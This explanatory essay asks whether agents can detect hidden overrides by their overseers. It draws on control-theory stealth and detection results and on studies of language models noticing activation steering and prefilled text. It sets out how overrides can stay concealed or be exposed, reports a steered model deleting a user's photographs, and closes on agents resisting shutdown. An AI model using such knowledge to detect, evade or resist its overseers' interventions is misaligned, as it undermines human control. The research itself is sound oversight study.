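Suppose the warehouse robot carries a refrigerated box. It measures its position x₁ in metres, but has no sensor for x₂, the number of degrees by which the box is colder than the room. Each minute,

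x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) + u₁(k)
x₂(k+1) = 0.9·x₂(k) + u₂(k)
y(k) = x₁(k)

where u₁ is the drive command and u₂ is the cooling. With u₂ at 2, the box settles at 20 degrees below room temperature. If the supervisor overrides the cooling and sets it to zero, the box is only 7 degrees below after ten minutes, yet y is exactly what it would have been. However clever the robot's software is, it can't find the override in its readings. If the supervisor sets the drive command to zero instead, the position stops changing and the next reading contradicts the robot's prediction. No adjustment to the cooling can disguise that.

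Now suppose the cooler takes power from the motors, and each unit of cooling slows the robot by 0.05 metres a minute. Switching the cooler off speeds the robot up by 0.1 metres a minute, and the position sensor shows this. The supervisor can still hide the override by reducing the drive command by the same amount. To do so, the supervisor must control both the cooling and drive commands and know the 0.05 figure exactly.

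Hidden effects can be serious. In one example from Pasqualetti and colleagues, an attack destabilizes a small simulated power grid without leaving any trace in its measurements. In another, someone steals water from a reservoir undetected, which requires controlling some of the readings as well as the water.

To tell that something is wrong, the detector also needs a memory and a model of how the machine's internal state should change over time. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that a monitor can't detect any interference with that state if it only compares readings taken at the same moment. For example, a robot standing still at the 12-metre mark gives the same position reading as one driving past it.

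An agent may detect an override without being able to identify which parts of the machine the supervisor changed. If it can detect every interference with up to four variables, it can identify the affected variables only when two or fewer are affected.

### Noise and divergence

Real sensors are noisy, which gives an interferer more room. Interference that is undetectable without noise remains so with it, and some interference that would otherwise show can pass for noise. The usual measure of how well it passes is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

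D(p‖q) = ∫ p(x)·ln[p(x)/q(x)] dx

Here p is the distribution of the agent's readings with the override and q is the distribution without it. The divergence is the average evidence, in units called nats, that a reading taken during the override gives that the override is happening. It is zero only if p and q are the same.

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, apply this to a linear machine with Gaussian noise whose control signal an interferer can replace. They call the interference strictly stealthy if no detector does better than random guessing, so that its chance of catching a real override never exceeds its chance of a false alarm. They prove that this holds if and only if

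D(readings with override ‖ readings without) = 0

for every length of record.

Bai and colleagues also define an approximate version of stealth. Among detectors that catch at least some fixed share of real overrides, the best can usually reduce their false-alarm probability exponentially as the number of readings k grows. The interference is ε-stealthy if that probability can't fall faster than about e^(−εk). With ε at 0.01, a detector needs roughly 920 readings to get its false-alarm probability down to 1 in 10,000. They prove that ε-stealth requires a long-run divergence of at most ε per reading. This condition is also sufficient if the readings are ergodic, meaning that averages over one long run settle to their expected values.

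The same theory limits what a stealthy interferer can achieve. Bai and colleagues measure the effect by how much worse the controller becomes at predicting the machine's output. For a machine with one sensor, the largest possible increase z in the mean squared prediction error, in units of the residual's normal variance, solves

z − ln(1 + z) = 2ε

| Permitted divergence per reading, ε | Largest increase in error, z |
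|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 3.5 |

The top row matters most to overseers because it shows that a strictly stealthy interferer can't make the controller's predictions any worse. This assumes the machine has no zero dynamics for the interferer to exploit, so the result doesn't cover the refrigerated box.

An override that keeps each residual small can still be detected, because Bai and colleagues show that the divergence also grows when successive residuals become correlated. For example, ten consecutive residuals of ordinary size would all have the same sign by chance only about once in 500 sets of ten.

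The trade-off depends on how closely the sensors follow the state. Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks*, derive a formula for a machine with a single state and a single sensor. In the special case where successive readings are independent, the smallest divergence per reading is

½·[ρ − ln(1 + ρ)], with ρ = c²·d/σ²

where d is the mean squared change in the state, c is how strongly the sensor responds to the state, and σ² is the normal variance of the readings. Halving c lets the interferer cause four times the change for the same divergence. Their monitor uses only the readings. An agent that also remembers its own commands can explain part of the normal variation, so it has less noise to search through.

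### How long detection takes

An agent can detect a small but persistent override by adding up weak evidence. Suppose its residuals normally have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an override shifts the mean to f. The divergence is then f²/2 per step.

A standard detector called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds f·r − f²/2 to a running total after each residual r. If the total drops below zero, the detector resets it to zero, and if it passes a threshold b, the detector raises an alarm. In normal operation, the total tends to fall by f²/2 a step, and during the override it tends to rise by the same amount. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the average time between false alarms grows in proportion to e^b, while the delay in catching a real change is about b/D. To average 10,000 steps between false alarms, b must be around ln(10,000), or 9.2. The delay is therefore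 about

ln(10,000) / (f²/2)

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence. The detector needs 9.2 nats of evidence before it can raise the alarm, and each step adds f²/2 nats.

For the warehouse robot, suppose each step is one second and the residual is the error in the distance moved. Suppose also that this error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres and is independent from one second to the next. If the robot moves at half a metre per second, a 2% cut in speed shortens the distance moved by 1 centimetre each second, so f has a magnitude of 0.5.

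| Shift f | Cut in speed | Divergence per step | Delay with CUSUM | Delay if the robot tests each residual alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.125 | 74 steps | 1,600 steps |
| 1 | 4% | 0.5 | 18 steps | 300 steps |
| 2 | 8% | 2 | 5 steps | 23 steps |

The last column assumes the same rate of false alarms. For a full stop, one reading is still enough.

The CUSUM delays are first-order approximations, which are accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. A more exact formula gives about 49, 15 and 4 steps. Both formulas assume that the size and direction of the shift are known in advance. A robot that has to look for many possible shifts will usually need longer.

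An interferer who knows how the detector's false-alarm limit is set can delay detection longer by choosing a very small shift. For a fixed shift, the detection delay grows only with ln γ, where γ is the average time between false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that if the interferer shrinks the shift fast enough as γ increases, the delay can grow in proportion to γ itself. The detector then takes about as long to catch the interference as to raise a false alarm.

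For instance, with γ at 10,000 and f at 0.01, the usual formula predicts a delay of 184,000 steps. That can't be right, because the detector would raise a false alarm long before then. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) finds that an interferer does the most total damage before detection by making the shift proportional to 1/√γ, as in this example, where 0.01 = 1/√10,000.

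Even that maximum is tiny for a supervisor trying to limit a robot. A shift of 0.01 slows the robot by 0.2 millimetres a second. Over 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours), it would fall 2 metres behind on a 5-kilometre journey. If the robot could also read a position marker on the floor, it would notice that it was 2 metres behind.

### Overrides in decision processes

An agent that chooses among actions such as "deliver" and "wait" doesn't fit linear equations well. The decision processes used in reinforcement learning are a better model.

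*Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a controller that chooses actions and a separate actuator that may carry out different ones. The controller sees every state but learns nothing about its reward until the end, when it learns only the average. The paper proves that the actuator can stay hidden indefinitely if its substitutions don't change the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Otherwise, the controller will eventually detect the substitutions with certainty.

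At a junction, for example, the robot can choose "go", "hold" or "request a slot". "Go" always takes it to the depot, "hold" always leaves it where it is, and "request a slot" gets it to the depot half the time. If the robot always requests a slot, the supervisor can flip a coin and substitute "go" or "hold". The robot still reaches the depot half the time, so the states it observes provide no evidence of the override. If the supervisor always substitutes "hold", the robot never leaves the junction and soon has strong evidence of interference.

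Such substitutions are possible only when the mix of actions can change without changing the odds of any next state. The simplest case is two actions with identical transitions but different rewards. For example, the robot might set a crate down gently or drop it, and its record would show "crate delivered" either way.

An agent is much harder to fool if it remembers its own choices. Suppose the robot flips a coin between "go" and "hold", and the supervisor reverses every choice. The robot still visits the depot as often as before, so it can't detect the reversal from states alone. But if it remembers choosing "go" and finds itself still at the junction, it notices at once.

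Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, analyse an agent with this kind of memory. The interferer sits between the agent and its surroundings and replaces actions. Russo and Proutiere measure how detectable this is by

I = average of D(P′(·|s, a) ‖ P(·|s, a))

where P(·|s, a) is the distribution of next states that the agent expects after choosing action a in state s, and P′(·|s, a) is the distribution that actually follows. The average runs over the states and choices that occur during the interference. If the agent allows an average of T steps between false alarms, its worst-case delay is at least about ln(T)/I when T is large.

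I is zero only if, wherever it matters, the substituted actions lead to the same distribution of next states as the chosen ones. If the agent observes the full state, a perfectly hidden override therefore can't change how that state evolves. A supervisor who wants to keep the robot out of an aisle is trying to change the robot's position, which is part of the state.

Russo and Proutiere also warn that a small change isn't necessarily hard to detect. If the replacement action produces a state that the chosen action could never have produced, a single step can reveal the change. They simulate an inventory manager who places orders while demand varies at random. One interferer could change each order by only a few units, while another chose its changes to keep I low. Both reduced the manager's reward by a similar amount, but the manager's detector took about three times as long to catch the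 second.

The random demand helps hide the interference, but a robot that almost always moves when told to has little randomness to hide a supervisor's override. Russo and Proutiere find that randomizing the interference generally makes it harder to detect, but a supervisor can't make much use of this because an emergency stop has to work every time.

### Controlling what the agent sees

An interferer that can change the agent's observations may be able to conceal even large effects perfectly. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) calls such interference a perfect illusory attack if the observations and actions have exactly the same distribution as without it, so that the divergence between the two distributions is zero.

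They give an example with one decision. The world starts in state A one time in three and in state B two times in three. The agent sees the state and picks one of two actions, and the right action depends on the state. Without interference, its expected reward is 1. An interferer who always shows it the wrong state can cut this to 0, but the agent then sees A two times in three instead of one, so over many trials it can tell something is wrong.

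A more careful interferer always shows B when the state is A, and shows A half the time when the state is B. The agent then sees A with probability ⅔ × ½ = ⅓, the same as without interference, and sees B the rest of the time. It sees the true state in only a third of trials. Its expected reward is 1/6, compared with the 0 that the interferer could impose if it didn't need perfect concealment.

For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues show the agent a false starting point, then generate each later observation from the environment's normal rules and the agent's own actions. The simulated world that Riedl and Harrison proposed for interrupted robots works in much the same way.

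Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested approximate illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. A detector tuned to wrongly flag 3% of normal runs caught older kinds of attack almost every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks recognized the older attacks but flagged illusory attacks about as often as normal runs. That sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. The detector results depend on the detector used, whereas the zero-divergence result holds for every detector that sees only those observations and actions.

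What an overseer can hide therefore depends mostly on what the agent observes:

| What the agent observes | What can stay completely hidden |
|---|---|
| The whole state and its own past choices | Overrides that make no difference to the state |
| The whole state, but not its past choices | Substitutions that leave the odds of each transition unchanged |
| Part of the state | Overrides whose effects stay in the rest |
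| Only what the overseer supplies | In principle, any override |

An overseer who wants to hide a consequential override has to limit or control what the agent sees. For a warehouse robot halted in an aisle, that would mean controlling its position sensor, cameras, clock and messages from fleet control. If the overseer overlooked any one of these, it could reveal the stop to the robot.

Some pauses of software agents are much easier to hide. If a coding agent works entirely inside one virtual machine, the overseer can freeze the machine and restart it later with every file and running program as it was. The agent can then detect the pause only by checking an outside clock or contacting a server that kept running.

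### What the proofs assume

The assumptions in these proofs favour the interferer in some ways and the detector in others. Pasqualetti and colleagues assume that the interferer knows the whole system and its current state and has unlimited computing power. This is a cautious assumption in security work, because a defence that withstands such an attacker will also withstand weaker ones. It is optimistic for an overseer who wants to hide an override, because the theorems show that a hidden override exists, but a real overseer may not know the system well enough to find it.

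*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) separates three things an interferer may have: knowledge of the system, the ability to read its signals, and the ability to change them. An interferer can block signals without knowing the system, but needs a detailed model and access to all the sensor and command channels to hide arbitrary changes. An overseer often has that access but rarely has a perfect model of a busy warehouse.

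On the agent's side, the proofs usually assume an accurate model of normal operation. Teixeira and colleagues describe a detector that allows for model error by raising an alarm only when

‖r‖ ≥ δᵣ + δ_α

Here ‖r‖ is the size of the residual, δᵣ allows for errors in the model and persistent disturbances, and δ_α is a further margin that limits false alarms. Suppose worn wheels and uneven floors can change the robot's progress by up to 3 centimetres a second in ways its model doesn't predict. A supervisor who cuts its speed by 2 centimetres a second stays within that allowance. Collecting more readings won't help, because worn wheels would produce the same average residual. A full stop, which changes the speed by 50 centimetres a second, is still obvious. An agent that trusts a poor model too much will see interference where there is none.

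Change detection also needs a baseline period of normal operation. If a supervisor has halted traffic in aisle 7 at every change of shift since the robot was installed, the halts are part of its baseline. The robot would detect no change, although it could still predict the halts. An environment that keeps changing causes a similar problem, because the robot may adjust its model to a gradual override as it would to wheel wear.

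A short override can go undetected because it gives the detector too little data, but only if the override is also weak. For example, a 2% speed cut that lasts 20 seconds supplies about 2.5 nats of evidence, and the detector needs 9.2.

### An agent that runs its own tests

An agent could actively test for an override by adding a small random wobble to its steering and checking whether the wobble shows up in its camera images. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) describes this idea for a machine whose sensor may report false readings. A sensor with access to every command can generate false readings with realistic noise, which the controller can't distinguish from genuine ones. But if the controller secretly adds a random signal to its commands, genuine readings will correlate with that signal. A sensor without access to the signal can't fake the correlation, so it has to report the real response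 or risk detection.

Such a test would expose an overseer who replayed old camera footage to a halted robot. It would not expose a good live simulation, because the simulation receives the robot's actual commands and can show the wobble. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear systems, test signals can't reveal interference that would be undetectable without them, even when the interferer doesn't know the signals. This is because the effects of the test and the interference add together. For example, a robot can't learn that its refrigerated box is warming up by wobbling its steering.

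The proof relies on that addition, so it doesn't apply to machines in which one input changes the effect of another. It also requires the sensors to stay the same. If the robot asks a worker to check the temperature of the box, it has in effect added a sensor, and the override is no longer hidden.

Li and colleagues discuss another active method, "moving target defense", in which the defender deliberately changes the system to make attacks easier to detect. They also report that checking the commands that reach a machine can reveal attacks more reliably than checking its outputs. In their model, attacks and faults leave traces in different parts of the combined record of commands and readings. This could help an agent distinguish an override from a broken part, but not determine whether the override came from its supervisor or an intruder.

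Agents that keep complete records can also look for interference later. If the warehouse robot learns how much its wheels wear each month, it can recalculate its old residuals with the better model. By June, it may easily recognize a speed limit in its March logs that it could not distinguish from worn wheels at the time.

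## How well language models notice interference with their own outputs and activations

Detection theory describes the limits of the best possible detector, but an actual agent may notice much less. Researchers have measured what language models notice by tampering with the models and asking them whether anything happened.

They mostly use prefills and activation steering, which are the closest measured equivalents of an override. A prefill inserts text as if the model had written it, much as Orseau and Armstrong's log records a forced action as the robot's own. Steering acts earlier, on the numbers behind the text. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers, the residual stream, through a series of layers that each add something to it. A researcher steers the model by adding a direction v at strength α:

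h′ = h + α·v

where h is the residual stream at the chosen layer. The equation for an attack on a command line had the same form, but there the addition changed a finished command. Here it changes the process that produces one.

A steered or prefilled model keeps running, whereas a stopped model computes nothing and can notice the stop only after it resumes, usually from text such as a timestamp or a tool's error message. The experiments are therefore better evidence about hidden overrides than about ordinary stops. In most of them, researchers also ask the model directly about tampering, which makes noticing easier than it would be during normal work.

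### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, steered Anthropic's Claude models towards single concepts. To get the steering direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request with other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. A model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own words.

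Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It usually missed weak injections, and strong ones made its output incoherent. After some late-layer injections, the model denied any injection, wrote the injected word, and then remarked that the word was odd.

In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, and even a lower rate could matter a great deal when interference is rare. Suppose somebody steers an agent on one step in a thousand. If the agent detects 20% of those steps and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, only about one report in fifty will be correct.

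Injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes". Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers from Opus 4.1. In small models, however, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributed the effect of injection to a general shift towards "yes", based on answers to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

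Opus 4.1 noticed much less when the prompt didn't mention injections. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered "yes" in 42% of steered trials and 20% of unsteered trials. But only 2 of the 50 steered replies suggested it had recognized what was happening.

### How a model produces the report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, detects injected concepts. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to unusual activations and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise promote the answer "no". The model names the concept using largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

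The ability to detect injections appears to come from post-training, which follows the initial training to predict text. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. After OLMo 3.1 32B was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, its false alarms fell to about zero, and it still detected some real injections.

Post-training can also hide what a model detects. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn to deny having internal states as they learn to refuse. A low detection rate may therefore mean that the model has the information but doesn't report it.

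Asking a model where interference occurred is a stricter test than asking whether it occurred. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) explains that the model must then choose among several places, so a general difference between altered and unaltered inputs helps it less. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, showed three open-weight models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one word or at none. The models had to answer with that word's label or "none", and only the first token of the answer counted.

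Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the models found the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Zou and colleagues kept only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. False alarms were much more common than in the yes-or-no tests, averaging 11% to 37% depending on the model. With one set of labels, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly named a position in 87% of clean trials. The zero false-alarm rates in other studies clearly depend on how the researchers word the question.

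Zou and colleagues also found that different parts of the model control whether it reports a change and which position it names. Restoring the parts that control reporting to their normal values suppressed the report, even when the other parts still encoded the position.

### Detecting a change without recognizing it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's test on two much larger open-weight models, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3 235B detected 4% to 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 4% to 32%. The models never named the right concept more than 14% of the time. Neither raised a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 trials without an injection and Llama had only 50.

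"Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong answers and was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models could identify the injected concept, but only imprecisely, their wrong answers should at least be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess the concept.

Their controls also raise doubts about the detection itself. At one of the better settings for Qwen, the steered model agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it agreed with either claim, so a tendency to agree doesn't explain all of those reports. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

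*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a largely negative result on whether models notice changes to their activations. Earlier researchers had found a direction in open-weight models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other sensations. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters while they answered neutral questions, then asked them what had changed. For comparison, Ferrara also ran the models without steering and with random directions that disrupted the output equally. In a further comparison, Ferrara removed the steering and showed the model its altered answer again, to measure how much it could infer from the text alone.

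Qwen 2.5 32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 steered trials. The smaller models' reports of pain, sadness and fear gave almost no information beyond what their altered text revealed. The two unmodified small models had false-alarm rates below 1%. Keeping the steering on while the model answered didn't change the conclusion.

The information was still in the models' activations, from which a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. After some training, the smaller models could report the state themselves on every held-out task. The steering also had serious effects. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen 2.5 32B deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials under the pain direction, but in no more than 29% under the sadness direction. For an overseer checking whether somebody has steered a model, an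 independent reading of its activations looks far more reliable than the model's own report.

### Training models to notice steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect injections. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The training data also included random directions, trials with no injection, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept.

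| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models raised a false alarm on clean inputs in this test. But when Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained and tested Gemma with injections a quarter of the way through its layers, it always claimed to detect one, even on clean inputs.

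Their theory treats a model's normal activations as noise with covariance Σ, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The strength of the evidence is then

SNR = α·√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

For normally distributed activations, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is half the square of this number, so doubling the steering strength quadruples the evidence. In Gemma, the detection rate was near zero at strengths below 1 and exceeded 90% at a strength of 2.

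Detection also depended on the steering direction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed steering directions by other methods and measured their cosine similarity to the directions used in training, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Gemma detected 64% to 96% of injections when the similarity was about 0.7 or higher, but at most 9% when it was below 0.3. Gemma had learned to detect steering similar to what it saw in training, so someone who steered it in an unfamiliar direction could probably avoid detection.

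The trained models were also easier to steer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards a particular wrong answer on 150 factual questions. Steering succeeded more often in all five after training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. In Gemma, the success rate rose from 14% to 40%. One reason is that strong steering often made the untrained models produce nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

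The training damaged the models more broadly, so the experiment does not show that noticing steering makes a model obey it. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 83% to 13%, and Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, compared with 1% before the training. The experiment does show that a model can report interference without being able to resist it, which is good if the interference is an overseer's override but bad if it is an attack. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which other models sometimes notice steering and recover from it.

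### Comparing an answer with an earlier intention

A model can sometimes recognize a prefill because its activations still hold what it was going to say. Lindsey asked Claude for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" direction into the activations before the prefilled answer, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for saying it. Injecting the same direction after the prefilled answer had no such effect.

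*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B. When asked to think of a food and describe it, the model tends to settle on a particular food before writing anything. If a researcher starts its answer with "Haggis is", the model can report, when asked, that this opening was prefilled. Asvin G. and Lindsey then replaced the model's stored activations for the request with those from a request to describe haggis. Across five topics, such replacements lowered the probability the model gave to a prefill from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. Replacing the stored intention with a different one could also make the model disown answers it had written freely.

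This works much like a residual, with the stored intention as the prediction and the text as the observation. Orseau and Armstrong's method, which records a forced action as the agent's own, would therefore not be enough for such a model, because the overseer would also have to change the stored intention.

### Prefill awareness

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of prefills. Models may disown harmful text only because they have learned to reject it, so Wang and colleagues used harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They wrote 1,527 of these with the help of GPT-5. For each of eight models, they kept the questions that the model answered the same way across seven rewordings.

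They then tampered with the model's side of the conversation in three ways. In thinking tampering, they wrote the start of some reasoning that leaned towards one option and cut it off mid-sentence. In direct-answer tampering, they wrote roughly the first 25 words of the visible answer. In past-turn tampering, they invented a complete earlier answer and had the user ask for a final decision. Afterwards, they asked the model whether all of its text was its own, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

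Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the tampering, depending on the kind, when the inserted text argued against its usual preference. It never flagged its own untampered text. Wang and colleagues summarize such results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of tampered cases a model flags and the share of untampered cases it accepts. Opus 4.5 scored 55% to 68%, where chance is 50%.

Three Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash detected tampering at rates above chance, while the other four models almost never reported any. Most false-alarm rates were at or near zero. The highest were 7.9% for Gemini 3 Flash on tampering with its thinking and 4.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tampering with past turns.

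These rates depend heavily on how the question is asked. Opus 4.5 detected considerably more tampering when Wang and colleagues let it reason before answering or described how a prefill works. Under the strongest questioning, it detected 95% of tampering with its thinking. Warning it about prefills in advance also raised detection, by 24 to 28 percentage points, and made it more likely to return to its usual preference. But in untampered conversations with an earlier turn, the warning raised the share of cases in which Opus abandoned its own earlier answer from 1% to 12%.

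### Flagging a prefill and resisting it

Wang and colleagues count a model as resisting if its final answer departs from the option the inserted text favoured. Across all models and kinds of tampering, the correlation between balanced detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

| Kind of tampering | Flagged it but followed it | Resisted it without flagging it |
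|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 11% | 25% |
| Direct answer | 28% | 12% |
| Past turn | 4% | 28% |

Different features of the inserted text explain whether models flag it and whether they resist it. Rewriting the text in another model's style made the Claude models much more likely to flag it but had almost no effect on whether they resisted. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference. For example, a model that prefers indie games may return to favoring them after an inserted argument for blockbusters, without detecting that someone else wrote the argument.

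Overseers therefore can't use either response to measure the other. A model that returns to its original plan after an override may not have detected the override.

### What gives a prefill away

Many of the cues that models use are superficial. When Opus 4.5 flagged thinking tampering and explained why, 97% of its explanations mentioned an unusual structure, mainly a visible tag marking the start of its reasoning. Opus rarely writes this tag in reply to casual questions. Wang and colleagues had to use it because some commercial models don't allow prefills in their real, hidden reasoning. The formatting may therefore explain much of the 95% detection rate. For the other kinds of tampering, the explanations more often mentioned style, or a contradiction between the earlier and later answers.

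Similar problems arose with longer transcripts of agents at work. In software-repair tasks, Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to identify a transcript as their own if the repair had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled nearly all of the repair transcripts as not its own, including most of its own successful ones. In another case, the testing software had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own, and its answers changed when Wang and colleagues removed the tags.

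Opus 4.5 also disowned 88% of transcripts in which earlier turns showed an AI behaving badly, which safety testers use to see whether a model will continue the bad behaviour. This figure may be less worrying than it looks, because a well-behaved model might disown bad behaviour whoever wrote it. Wang and colleagues had no comparable transcripts that Opus had written itself, so they couldn't measure false alarms, but *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) supports this explanation. None of the ten open-weight models it tested could reliably recognize harmful answers that a prefill had drawn out of them. On average, they claimed 27.3% of those answers as intended, and what recognition they showed came largely from reasoning about safety and refusal.

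Wang and colleagues' fairest comparison tested 14 models on the same conversations, in which some of the assistant's turns had been replaced with text from elsewhere. Opus 4.6 did best, with a 0.80 probability of rating a randomly chosen replaced turn as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When the models were asked just to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on the tampering, and they did so rarely. In an earlier post, *Prefill awareness*, Africa, Souly and colleagues reported the same pattern and called the ability inconsistent and shallow.

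### Self-monitoring or sensitivity to oddity

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions what a successful report of an injection proves. In Lindsey's test, a trial was unusual only if the researchers had changed the model's activations, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd. To distinguish this from detecting the injection itself, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but the researchers left its activations unchanged.

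When given only two possible answers, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected some injections and raised very few false alarms, as in Lindsey's results. But they also frequently reported an injection in the gaslight trials. Singh and colleagues also let the models choose between interference with the prompt, interference with the activations, and no interference. Llama performed near chance and chose activations too often, while Qwen mostly chose no interference. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference.

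Control engineers would call this detection without isolation, because the model detects that something has interfered with it but does not identify whether the cause is in its input or its activations.

Researchers disagree about whether detecting interference counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues say it does only if the model represents facts about its own internal states, such as that somebody has altered one of them. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, without monitoring itself in that sense. The warehouse robot's residual test is such a rule. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the model's report depends on the internal change, is produced by an internal route, and isn't just the injected concept appearing in the output.

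Sensitivity to oddity is the better explanation for the open-weight models' results, because it accounts for both the confusion in the gaslight trials and the guesses of "apple". The strongest evidence that a model can do more than sense oddity comes from the prefill experiments in which changing a stored intention changed whether the model accepted the text as its own. In those experiments, the model must be using information about its earlier state, though perhaps only in a narrow comparison. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders can't steer those models.

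An overseer has less reason to care which account is right, because a model that only notices that something is unusual can still detect a hidden override and change its behaviour. Such a model is also likely to misidentify the cause, which makes its reports less useful and its reactions harder to predict.

### Newer models

Stronger models have appeared since these experiments. Lindsey tested concept injection on Claude models up to Opus 4.1, and Wang and colleagues tested Claude models up to Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model behind both as the company's most capable yet.

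Related results on newer models are mixed. In mid-2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. This measures whether a model goes along with a prefill, so it doesn't show whether Sonnet 5 detects fewer of them. Sonnet 5 also said much more often than earlier models that it might be in a test, and a model that suspects a test may look harder for signs of tampering.

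More capable models won't necessarily report interference more accurately. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in Lindsey's tests, but performance didn't closely follow capability among the other Claude models. Opus 4.6 also denied producing much of its own work. Still, modest changes to how models were trained or questioned sharply raised detection in several of them. An overseer who relies on a hidden prefill or steering vector should therefore measure how often the model in use detects the interference and how often it raises false alarms on untouched text.

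## Does knowing about the stop give an agent a reason to resist it?

An agent can resist a stop by accident, as the fault-tolerant controller did when it cancelled the supervisor's speed limit, but it can resist on purpose only if it knows that somebody could stop it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that doesn't know people can shut it down, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. If an agent knows about its off switch and can interfere with it, the outcome also depends on what the agent wants.

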